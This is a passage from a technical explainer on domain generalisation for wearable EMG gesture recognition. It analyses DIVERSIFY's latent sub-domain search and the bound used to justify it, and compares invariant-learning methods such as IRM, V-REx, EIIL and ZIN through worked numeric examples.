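| 2. Update the features | Sub-domain and gesture combined, $s$ | None | $f$, $b_2$, $c_2$ |
| 3. Assign sub-domains | Sub-domain, $d'$ | Gesture, $y$ | $b_3$, $c_3$, $a_3$ |
| 4. Learn invariant features | Gesture, $y$ | Sub-domain, $d'$ | $b_4$, $c_4$, $a_4$ |

Steps 3 and 4 mirror each other. Neither changes the feature extractor, which keeps the extra computation small. In a timing comparison by Lu and colleagues, DIVERSIFY took 357 seconds and ERM took 306.

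After training, a window from a new wearer passes through $f$, $b_4$ and $c_4$, which output a gesture without using a sub-domain number.

### Combining sub-domain and gesture in one label

Step 2 trains the feature extractor to recognise the sub-domain and the gesture together. It treats every combination of the two as a separate class, with the label

$$s=d'C+y,$$

where $C$ is the number of gestures, $y$ runs from 1 to $C$ and $d'$ runs from 0 to $K-1$. With three sub-domains and six gestures, there are 18 labels:

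| Sub-domain $d'$ | Gesture 1 | Gesture 2 | Gesture 3 | Gesture 4 | Gesture 5 | Gesture 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

Gesture 4 in sub-domain 1, for example, has the label $1\times6+4=10$. In the first round no sub-domains exist yet, so the algorithm sets $d'=0$ everywhere. The combined label is then the gesture, and step 2 is ordinary training.

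The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{super}}=\mathbb E\,\ell\big(c_2(b_2(f(x))),\,s\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the correct label is 10 and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.25. The loss is then 1.39, even if the remaining 0.75 goes to label 4, which has the right gesture but the wrong sub-domain. Confusing two sub-domains costs as much as confusing two gestures.

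DIVERSIFY teaches the feature extractor about both gestures and sub-domains, even though the aim is to remove the sub-domains from the features. Lu and colleagues argue that using gesture labels alone would bias the features towards gestures, leaving too little information to find the sub-domains. Using sub-domain labels alone would cause the opposite bias and make gestures difficult to classify.

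There is another reason, which follows from the layout of the network. Step 4 can change only the layers after the feature extractor, and its bottleneck is a single fully connected layer. Such a layer can subtract the effect of a sub-domain only if the extractor provides that effect in a usable form. Suppose the extractor outputs two features, and sub-domain 1 raises the first by 2 and the second by 1:

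| Window | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 minus twice feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, sub-domain 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fist, sub-domain 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rest, sub-domain 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fist, sub-domain 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The combination in the last column separates rest from fist, which no single threshold on feature 1 can do, and it no longer depends on the sub-domain. It would also work for a new wearer whose signal raises feature 1 by 4 and feature 2 by 2, but not for one whose signal changes feature 1 without changing feature 2.

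### From soft centroids to sub-domain numbers

Step 3 assigns the sub-domain numbers by clustering. Write $z_i=b_3(f(x_i))$ for the features of window $i$ and $\delta_k(x_i)$ for the probability that the classifier $c_3$ gives to sub-domain $k$. The algorithm first computes a "soft" centroid for each sub-domain, to which every window contributes in proportion to its probability:

$$\tilde\mu_k=\frac{\sum_i\delta_k(x_i)\,z_i}{\sum_i\delta_k(x_i)}.$$

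DIVERSIFY assigns each window to its nearest soft centroid, $\tilde d'_i=\arg\min_k D(z_i,\tilde\mu_k)$, where $D$ is a distance. It then recomputes each centroid $\mu_k$ as the unweighted average of the windows assigned to it, and reassigns each window to the nearest new centroid, $d'_i=\arg\min_k D(z_i,\mu_k)$.

An invented example with five windows, two features and two sub-domains shows the effect. It uses straight-line distance.

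| Window | Features | Probability of 0 and 1 | Distance to soft centroids 0 and 1 | First number | Distance to recomputed centroids 0 and 1 | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.28, 4.25 | 0 | 1.05, 6.50 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.90, 3.80 | 0 | 1.05, 6.02 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.89, 2.94 | 0 | 0.67, 5.22 | 0 |
| D | (3, 1) | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.26, 1.20 | 1 | 2.67, 3.35 | **0** |
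| E | (9, 4) | 0.4, 0.6 | 7.66, 5.61 | 1 | 9.17, 3.35 | 1 |

The probabilities for sub-domain 0 add up to 3, so the first coordinate of its soft centroid is $(0.6\times1+0.4\times3+0.4\times9)/3=1.8$. The two soft centroids, (1.8, 1.4) and (3.8, 1.9), are close together because every window contributes to both. Window D is slightly nearer to the second. The recomputed centroids, (0.33, 1) and (6, 2.5), are much farther apart, and D is now nearer to the first. D is therefore assigned to sub-domain 0, even though the classifier gave sub-domain 1 a higher probability.

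Lu and colleagues credit the idea of clustering features and then training on the clusters to DeepCluster, a method for unlabelled images. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, had already used the same sequence of soft centroids, nearest-centroid labels and recomputed centroids to adapt an image classifier to a new domain. They found that recomputing the centroids once was enough.

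Their clusters, however, represent object classes. The probabilities come from a classifier that was trained on labelled images of these classes and stays fixed during adaptation, so each cluster has a known meaning from the start. DIVERSIFY trains its sub-domain classifier without true domain labels. In the first round, $b_3$ and $c_3$ are still untrained, so the first split depends partly on their random starting weights. If the sub-domain classifier gave every window the same probabilities, all soft centroids would coincide and the distances could not separate the windows.

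Liang and colleagues also add a loss that keeps the predictions spread over all classes. DIVERSIFY has no such term, and nothing in its formulas keeps the sub-domains similar in size. In the example, one of the two sub-domains ends up with a single window. If every window joined the same sub-domain, step 4 would have nothing to match and would train on gestures alone, as ERM does.

### Removing the gesture before assigning sub-domains

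The most obvious clusters in a set of gesture recordings are the gestures themselves. To find something else, step 3 trains its layers with two losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{self}}+\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}=\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(c_3(z),\,d'\big)+\ell\big(a_3(R_{\lambda_1}(z)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $R_{\lambda_1}$ is the reversal layer with strength $\lambda_1$. The classifier $c_3$ learns to predict the sub-domain, and the discriminator $a_3$ learns to predict the gesture. As in DANN, the bottleneck minimises the difference, $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}-\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$. Its features should make sub-domains easy to recognise and gestures hard to recognise. (Since the assignment comes before this training, the first round's split does not benefit from it.)

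Step 4 uses the same arrangement with the labels exchanged:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dom}}=\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(c_4(z),\,y\big)+\ell\big(a_4(R_{\lambda_2}(z)),\,d'\big)\Big],\qquad z=b_4(f(x)).$$

The bottleneck is now trained to reduce the classifier's loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$. This step is DANN with pseudo domain labels, and it updates only the layers after the feature extractor.

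Suppose the clusters from step 3 were simply the gestures. In step 4, the classifier and the discriminator would then solve the same problem. If both solved it equally well, each would have the same loss $L$, and the bottleneck would minimise

$$L-\lambda_2L=(1-\lambda_2)L.$$

With $\lambda_2=0.1$, the bottleneck would still learn to distinguish gestures, with a slightly weaker gradient. With $\lambda_2=1$, the two gradients would cancel. With $\lambda_2=10$, the bottleneck would learn to remove the information that the classifier needs.

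A partial overlap between sub-domains and classes also limits accuracy. Suppose six equally common gestures form three sub-domains, each containing two whole gestures. If the features contain no information about the sub-domain, the classifier can pick the right pair of gestures only by chance, so its accuracy cannot exceed one in three. This is an extreme case of the problem with unequal class proportions across sub-domains.

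Removing gesture information from the features in step 3 avoids the problem if the removal is complete. The sub-domain number depends only on the features $z$, so if these are statistically independent of the gesture, the number is too. Every sub-domain then contains the same mix of gestures, and matching no longer forces errors. In practice, the removal is incomplete, and its extent depends on $\lambda_1$.

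This solution has a drawback, because some real domains do differ in their mix of classes. In the wind-tunnel recordings, features that track the sensors' drift also help identify the gas, so step 3 would suppress them. The clusters would then have to reflect something other than drift, and step 4 would not target the drift. DIVERSIFY is therefore better suited to changes that affect all classes alike, such as a thicker layer of fat under every sensor, than to shortcuts that predict the label.

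### How the sub-domains move apart

*DIVERSIFY* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the original paper, states the goal of the search as maximising the divergence between each pair of latent distributions. The method never computes this divergence, and none of its losses includes one between sub-domains, whereas AdaRNN computes such a distance for every split it considers. In DIVERSIFY, the separation comes indirectly from the clustering and the training that follows it.

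The clustering increases the distance between the cluster averages. With straight-line distance, the total squared distance of the windows from their overall mean is the sum of a part within clusters and a part between them. This total is fixed, so when assigning windows to the nearest centroid reduces the part within clusters, the part between them grows. In the five-window example, the total is 66.4. The part between clusters is 41.2 after the first assignment and 58.4 after window D moves to the other cluster.

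The sub-domain classifier's loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$, then changes the features. With two sub-domains and a linear classifier, let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the classifier's weight vectors and $p$ the probability it gives to a window's assigned sub-domain. The loss pushes the features of a window in sub-domain 1 in the direction $w_1-w_0$, and those of a window in sub-domain 0 in the opposite direction. The push is proportional to $1-p$. For the final assignments, $p$ is 0.4 for window D and 0.8 for window A, so the push on D is three times as strong.

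Sub-domains that are easier to recognise also have a larger estimated $\mathcal H$-divergence. If the best classifier's error on two sub-domains of equal size falls from 20% to 5%, the estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. Training a classifier to recognise the sub-domains, and the bottleneck to help it, can therefore substitute for maximising the divergence. In the next round, step 2 trains the feature extractor on the same numbers, which tends to make the clusters even easier to separate.

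However, a large divergence between the clusters does not show that the algorithm has found real domains, because it can produce well-separated sub-domains from a single distribution. Suppose a feature is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Two centroids at 0.25 and 0.75 divide the windows at 0.5, and a classifier with that threshold tells the halves apart without error. The divergence is then 2, although the halves do not differ by wearer, sensor or time.

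The procedure also does not guarantee the largest possible divergence. It reassigns the windows only twice per round, starting from centroids that depend on earlier training. It compares each window only with cluster averages, so it cannot separate two sub-domains that have the same average but different spreads, unless the feature extractor encodes the difference in spread as a feature. Removing gesture information rules out further splits, including some with a large divergence. The search therefore aims for the worst case, but it returns one clustering that training has made easier to recognise.

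### Windows without an order in time

DIVERSIFY's centroid formulas contain no time stamps, so it could group the last gestures of a wearer's first series with the last gestures of the second series if tired muscles produced similar features in both. To put those gestures in one group, AdaRNN would have to include everything recorded between them. DIVERSIFY can also put windows from different people into the same sub-domain, which suits a dataset in which some wearers resemble each other.

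This freedom makes the search much harder. A three-second gesture with 29 windows can be divided into three consecutive periods in 378 ways, but if each window can take any of three numbers, there are $3^{29}$ assignments, or about 69 trillion. Scoring them all is impractical even for one gesture, so DIVERSIFY relies on a quick local search.

It also discards useful information. Fatigue, sweat and a slipping electrode usually affect many consecutive windows, but DIVERSIFY does not encourage neighbouring windows to share a sub-domain. Two windows that share half their samples can end up in different sub-domains because of noise in the other half. Penalising changes of sub-domain between consecutive windows would be a compromise between DIVERSIFY's free assignment and AdaRNN's fixed periods.

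### The precursor for images

Matsuura and Harada (2019) had already used clustering followed by adversarial matching in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*. They trained image classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches without labels for these styles. They faced the same difficulty, because image features tend to cluster by the object shown rather than by style.

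To solve this, they chose features that carry little information about the object. They took the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the whole image, from the lower layers of the network. Research on style transfer (redrawing one image in the style of another) had shown that these statistics capture style. Every epoch, the algorithm clusters the images by these statistics with k-means, then trains a domain discriminator through a reversal layer, using the cluster numbers as labels.

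They trained on three of the four styles at a time and tested on the fourth. The averages below are for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with three clusters.

| Source of the domain labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 72.3% |
| Clusters of raw layer outputs | 72.5% |
| Clusters of style statistics from the first epoch only | 73.6% |
| The true styles | 74.1% |
| Clusters of style statistics, renewed every epoch | 74.4% |

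The choice of features to cluster matters most. In Matsuura and Harada's experiments, clustering raw layer outputs gave almost no gain over ERM, while clustering style statistics did about as well as using the true styles. Their clusters agreed closely with the true styles and only weakly with the object categories. On another dataset, whose four domains are all photographs, the gain over ERM was at most half a point.

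The same statistics would be a poor choice for EMG. The standard deviation of a channel over a window is close to its root-mean-square amplitude, and Lobov and colleagues recognised gestures from the eight channels' amplitudes alone. Clustering on these statistics would therefore mostly group windows by gesture. DIVERSIFY learns to remove gesture information, so nobody has to know in advance which properties of a signal belong to the domain.

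The two methods also differ in where they remove domain information. Matsuura and Harada let the reversed gradient reach the feature extractor, which they note makes it harder to find features for the clustering. They partly address this by taking the statistics from lower layers. DIVERSIFY avoids the problem by learning invariant features in separate layers, so the extractor can keep information about sub-domains. The disadvantage is that a single bottleneck layer has to remove all of that information.

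Choosing the nearest centroid is not differentiable, so DIVERSIFY alternates between assigning sub-domain labels and training on them, as the earlier image method does. This weakens the contrast Lu and colleagues draw when they describe that method as not trainable end to end and AdaRNN as non-differentiable.

DIVERSIFY lacks some of the safeguards in Matsuura and Harada's image method. Their method gives small clusters more weight in the discriminator's loss, because a discriminator can otherwise do well by always predicting the largest cluster. It also renumbers the clusters every epoch to match the previous numbering as closely as possible. DIVERSIFY needs renumbering less, because its soft centroids start from a classifier trained on the previous round's numbers.

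### Choosing the number of sub-domains

The number of sub-domains, $K$, is the main quantity that DIVERSIFY cannot determine automatically, and Lu and colleagues list it first among the method's limitations. Too few sub-domains put different distributions in the same group, while too many make the sub-domain numbers harder to assign and the invariant features harder to learn. Each additional sub-domain also adds $C$ combined labels to step 2, which leaves fewer windows per label. In the extended paper, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset may have no optimal $K$, and they searched values from 2 to 10 for their experiments on detecting unknown classes.

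Each run of the EMG experiment holds out one of the four groups of nine wearers, according to *DIVERSIFY*, the Microsoft web page that accompanies the code.

| Test group | $K$ | Combined labels in step 2 | Rounds | Epochs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 120 | 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Any two of these runs share 18 of their 27 training wearers, yet $K$ ranges from 2 to 20. Such similar groups of people are unlikely to differ that much in how many distributions they contain, so $K$ is better understood as a setting that affects training than as a count of real domains. The runs don't isolate its effect, because other settings vary too. These include alpha1 and alpha, which appear to be $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and range from 0.1 to 5 and from 0.1 to 10, respectively. Matsuura and Harada, by contrast, found no significant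 relation between accuracy and the number of clusters.

The extended paper gives two possible reasons why DIVERSIFY did worse than other methods on some groups in a stress dataset. One is the limited search over $K$. The other is that both the worst-case search and the distribution matching rely on DANN-style adversarial training, so the results suffer when that training goes badly.

Lu and colleagues also leave open what the sub-domains mean. A sub-domain might correspond to muscle fatigue, a displaced bracelet or nothing a person could identify. They suggest that human knowledge might lead to better sub-domains, but DIVERSIFY has no step where a user could supply it.

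DIVERSIFY leaves forecasting, which AdaRNN handles, to future work. The combined labels require a fixed set of classes, and so does the discriminator that removes class information. A forecast is a number on a continuous scale, so both parts would need replacing.

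## What the theory supports and what it rules out

Lu and colleagues justify DIVERSIFY's search for a wide split with an error bound, Proposition 2.1. They adapted it from Sicilia and colleagues' restatement of a bound for several training domains and an unseen target.

### Proposition 2.1 and its proof

Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the sub-domains, $a_1,\dots,a_K$ non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $P_a=\sum_i a_iP_i$ the resulting mixture. As before, $d$ stands for $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. Write $M=\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j)$ for the largest gap between two sub-domains. The proposition uses a set $\mathcal O$ of distributions that lie within $M$ of the mixture, so $d(P_a,S)\le M$ for every $S$ in $\mathcal O$. Then for any classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$,

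$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\lambda'+\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i(h)+\tfrac12\min_{S\in\mathcal O}d(S,P_T)+\tfrac12M,$$

where $\lambda'$ is a joint-error term.

The proof applies the Ben-David bound for two domains twice, with some $S$ from $\mathcal O$ as a stepping stone:

1. From $S$ to the target, the bound gives $\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12d(S,P_T)+\lambda'_1$.
2. From the mixture to $S$, it gives $\varepsilon_S(h)\le\varepsilon_{P_a}(h)+\tfrac12d(P_a,S)+\lambda'_2$.
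3. Substitute the second line into the first. The error on the mixture is $\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i(h)$, the distance $d(P_a,S)$ is at most $M$, and $\lambda'=\lambda'_1+\lambda'_2$. Choosing the $S$ nearest to the target completes the proof.

Lu and colleagues neglect $\lambda'$, which they consider small in practice. Ordinary training on the gesture labels reduces the second term, and matching the sub-domains in step 4 reduces the last term. The third term motivates the search. Because the target is unknown, they see enlarging $\mathcal O$ as the only way to bring $\mathcal O$ nearer to it, and $\mathcal O$ grows with $M$. Step 3 therefore tries to make $M$ large, and step 4 then makes it small.

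### A wider split cannot tighten the bound

The trouble with this reading is that $M$ appears in both places. The calculation that follows is a derivation from the definitions, not a result that Lu and colleagues state. Let $D=d(P_a,P_T)$ be the divergence between the mixture and the target. For every $S$ in $\mathcal O$, the triangle inequality gives

$$D\le d(P_a,S)+d(S,P_T)\le M+d(S,P_T).$$

The last two terms of the proposition therefore add up to at least $D/2$, the entire divergence term of the plain two-domain bound with the mixture as its source. If each sub-domain is weighted by its share of the data, the mixture is the complete training set, however the data is split. So, ignoring joint error, splitting the data does not improve the bound.

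If $\mathcal O$ contains every distribution that the condition allows, the two terms sum to exactly $\tfrac12\max(D,M)$. When $M<D$, $\mathcal O$ includes a blend of training and target windows in which the target's share is $M/D$. This blend lies at distance $M$ from the training data and $D-M$ from the target, so widening the split lowers one term and raises the other by the same amount. Once $M$ reaches $D$, $\mathcal O$ contains the target itself, and widening the split further only raises the last term.

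In the earlier example with one sensor, training amplitudes are uniform between 0 and 4, target amplitudes are uniform between 1 and 5, and a threshold of 2 is correct everywhere. Here $D=0.5$, so the plain bound is 25%. The table shows four ways to split the training windows into two equal parts.

| Share of each part's windows below 2 | $M$ | Half the distance from $\mathcal O$ to the target | $M/2$ | Bound |
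|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 75% and 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100% and 0% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A search for the largest gap would select the last row, where the bound excludes no error value, even though the actual error is zero in all four rows.

The weights may also differ from the sub-domains' shares. They then describe a reweighted training set, which may lie closer to the target, but the plain bound for that set is again at least as good. However, $\lambda'$ can be smaller than the plain bound's joint error, because each half of $\lambda'$ may use a different classifier. Computing either quantity requires target labels, and an argument that neglects $\lambda'$ cannot rely on this difference. If one classifier in $\mathcal H$ is right everywhere, both $\lambda'$ and the joint error can be zero.

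Lu and colleagues also measured the $\mathcal H$-divergence on PAMAP and found it larger between DIVERSIFY's sub-domains than between the original groups of people. This is evidence that the search separates the data as intended. They also cite the proposition to claim that a larger divergence "brings better generalization", but the proposition does not support this. $M$ enters the bound with a plus sign, so a larger $M$ raises the bound, and the improvement in the third term at best cancels that increase.

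### What changes when the features are relearned

So far the features have stayed fixed, but DIVERSIFY uses one bottleneck layer to find the sub-domains in step 3 and another to match them in step 4. The same two sub-domains can therefore be far apart in the first layer's features and close together in the second's.

The original reading still fails, because a bound that combined the large $\mathcal O$ from step 3 with the small $M$ from step 4 would measure distances in two different feature spaces, which the proposition does not cover. For the features of step 4 alone, the triangle inequality still holds, so the two terms are at least half the divergence between the training data and the target in those features. A split can reduce this lower bound only by leading the network to learn features in which the training data and the target are more alike.

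Whether it does so depends on what the split separates. Suppose amplitude ranges from 0 to 4 in training and from 4 to 8 for a new wearer. The ratio between two sensors determines the gesture and has the same distribution everywhere. The noise level varies within the training data, and it varies in the same way for the new wearer. A network whose features include amplitude starts with $D=2$.

| Windows split by | $M$ before matching | What matching removes | $D$ after matching |
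|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | Nothing | 2 |
| Noise level | 2 | Noise level | 2 |
| Amplitude | 2 | Amplitude | 0 |

Splits by noise and by amplitude are equally wide, but only the amplitude split helps. The theory therefore supports matching distributions across a split that resembles the coming change in distribution, but gives no reason to choose a split by its width.

Relearning can also raise the joint error, as in the earlier example where matching two domains put opposite labels on the same feature values. Lu and colleagues, like Sicilia and colleagues, have to assume that this error stays small.

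### Invariance when the domains are known

Invariant learning requires the relation between features and label, $P(y\mid z)$, to be the same in every domain. It does not require the distribution of the features $z$ to match. Papers on invariant learning call domains "environments".

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define the aim as a feature extractor on top of which a single classifier is optimal in all domains at once. For the usual losses, this means that the average label for a given feature value is the same in every domain where that value occurs. Their first example has three variables:

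$$X_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear predictor of $Y$ has the following coefficients.

| Inputs | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

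Only the regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ is the same in both domains. ERM puts most of its weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs from it by noise of variance 10 or 20. If a new domain fixed $X_2$ at a million, ERM's predictions would be off by about 900,000. Distribution matching does no better here, because it penalises $X_1$, the feature worth keeping, for having a different variance in each domain.

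Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as defined requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the inner problem with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, $R_e$ is its risk in domain $e$, and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the risk in some domain, the predictor is not optimal there, and the gradient is not zero.

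In Spurious-Fourier, a network that follows the low frequency does best on the pooled data when it gives each answer a probability of 85%. This is overconfident in the first training domain, where the low frequency matches the label 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it matches 90% of the time. The gradients that IRMv1 penalises are +0.087 and −0.087. The high frequency is right 75% of the time in both domains, so a network that follows it with 75% confidence has zero penalty. Its cross-entropy, summed over the two domains, is 0.28 higher, so its total IRMv1 loss is lower only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 19.

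Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare only the risks. Their variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\Phi),\dots,R_m(\Phi)\big).$$

With error rates as risks, following the low frequency gives errors of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, and following the high frequency gives 25% in both. GroupDRO would select the low frequency because its worst error is only 20%. V-REx selects the high frequency once $\alpha$ exceeds 80. This raises the error in both training domains but makes the errors equal, and the rationale is that a difference between training domains may grow at test time. However, V-REx penalises a difference in error whether it comes from a shortcut or from one domain being noisier. Error rates for EMG wearers differ sixfold even within the same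 study, and a strong penalty could equalise them by making predictions worse for the wearers with low error rates.

Even when the domains are known, there may be too few to identify the invariant set of features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports a simulation with two features in which two domains left two candidates for that set, the first feature alone or both together. A third domain was needed to decide between them.

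How the domains differ matters as well as how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by $\gamma$, which is how much the average spurious feature changes between domains when the invariant features are held fixed. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one of the paper's models, the amount of data needed to recover them is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. Some spurious features can stay almost unchanged even when $\gamma$ is large, so the paper also requires variation in every spurious direction.

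This is a sound argument for using domains that differ in how well the shortcut works. Two domains with very different signal strengths contribute nothing if the shortcut works equally well in both. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases, with as few as two domains, where an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that did the same would contradict a hardness assumption about a related problem.

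### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

Without domain labels, one can search for domains that would reveal a shortcut. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), do this in two stages. They first train an ordinary classifier, usually with ERM, and freeze it as a reference model. They then give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to domain $e$ and adjust these probabilities to maximise the reference model's IRMv1 gradient penalty. In the second stage, they train a new model with IRM or GroupDRO on the inferred domains.

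Unlike AdaRNN and DIVERSIFY, Creager and colleagues' method searches for a change in the relation between features and label. They prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't.

If its reference model follows the low frequency, EIIL splits the pooled Spurious-Fourier training data into one domain with 85% of the signals and another with 15%. The low frequency is then right for every signal in the first domain and for none in the second. The high frequency is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM keeps it. In the original domains, the low frequency was right 80% and 90% of the time. The much larger difference between the inferred domains helps to explain why EIIL did better on a similar image task than IRM with the supplied domains.

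If the reference model had instead followed the high frequency, the same search would put the 75% of signals that it classifies correctly in one domain and the remaining 25% in the other. The high frequency would then look unstable, while the low frequency would be right 85% of the time in both domains. IRM would therefore keep the low frequency and fail in the test domain. EIIL works when ERM has learned the shortcut, but it can worsen generalisation when ERM has not.

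Another weakness of the objective is that a split can maximise it without containing any information about which feature is spurious. Creager and colleagues show that, for two classes, putting all examples of one class in the first domain and all examples of the other in the second achieves the maximum violation.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no search can avoid this dependence on luck if it has only inputs and labels. The argument begins with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$.

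In one process, $X_1$ is invariant and equals the label 75% of the time, while $X_2$ equals it 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. In the other process, $X_2$ is invariant and equals the label 85% of the time, while $X_1$ equals it 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other. Each domain supplies half the data. The table gives the probability of each combination, where a feature is "right" if it equals the label.

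| Process and domain | Both right | Only $X_1$ right | Only $X_2$ right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ invariant, domain 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| $X_1$ invariant, domain 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| $X_2$ invariant, domain 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| $X_2$ invariant, domain 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| Pooled data, either process | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

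The pooled data are identical, so every algorithm that sees only these data learns the same thing from both. If the spurious feature's agreement falls to 10% at test time, a classifier that follows $X_1$ scores 75% under the first process and 10% under the second. One that follows $X_2$ scores 10% and 85%. (With the high frequency as $X_1$ and the low frequency as $X_2$, the pooled row also describes the training data of Spurious-Fourier, if the two frequencies err independently.)

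The general theorem extends this to any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label. Another process can always generate the same data with a different set of invariant features, including some that were spurious before. For one invariant feature $X_v$ and one spurious feature $X_s$, the proof changes the order of generation. The new process draws $X_s$ first, then the label from $P(Y\mid X_s)$, then $X_v$ from $P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$. The product of these three distributions is the original joint distribution, but $X_s$ now causes the label and is therefore the invariant feature.

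Lin and colleagues tested this on two versions of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. In the standard version, the digit's shape is $X_1$, which is invariant, and its colour is $X_2$. In the mirror version, colour is invariant instead. The table shows accuracy on a test domain where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. LfF ("learning from failure") gives more weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong.

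| Method | Uses true domains | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, given only the invariant feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on the standard version but fails badly on the mirror version, as the argument about its reference model predicts. ERM and LfF do the reverse, because they rely mostly on colour in both. Testing only on the standard version would therefore make EIIL appear to solve the whole problem. IRM succeeds on both versions because the domain labels provide information missing from the pooled data. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further experiments with coloured digits in which IRMv1 fails, most visibly when colour is invariant.

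### Time as extra information

The theorem does not rule out methods that use information besides inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues call this extra information $Z$, and one of their examples is the time of each measurement. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the data into $K$ inferred domains. It compares the loss of a shared classifier with the losses of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. Training adjusts $\rho$ to make this difference large, and adjusts the feature extractor to make it small while still predicting well.

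ZIN identifies the invariant features $X_v$ under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. With $H(Y\mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known, they are:

1. For every function $\rho$, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the invariant features are known, the extra information must reveal nothing more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some function $\rho$ makes $H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))$ smaller than $H(Y\mid X_s^k)$ by at least a fixed amount. The extra information must expose each shortcut as unstable.

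Both are also necessary. If the first fails, ZIN discards some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones.

In the two-feature example, suppose that all the data from domain 1 came before the data from domain 2. Knowing which half of the recording a sample comes from then changes the remaining uncertainty, in bits, as follows.

| Process | Feature | Without time | With time |
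|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ invariant | $X_1$ | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| $X_1$ invariant | $X_2$ | 0.610 | 0.595 |
| $X_2$ invariant | $X_1$ | 0.811 | 0.802 |
| $X_2$ invariant | $X_2$ | 0.610 | 0.610 |

Knowing the time reduces the uncertainty only for the spurious feature, so it separates two processes that the pooled data could not. The differences are small, about a hundredth of a bit, so detecting them takes a lot of data.

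Lin and colleagues tried this on synthetic data whose spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half and less often in the second. The invariant feature agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time throughout. They tested on four domains in which the spurious feature agreed 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time. The table gives the lowest of the four accuracies.

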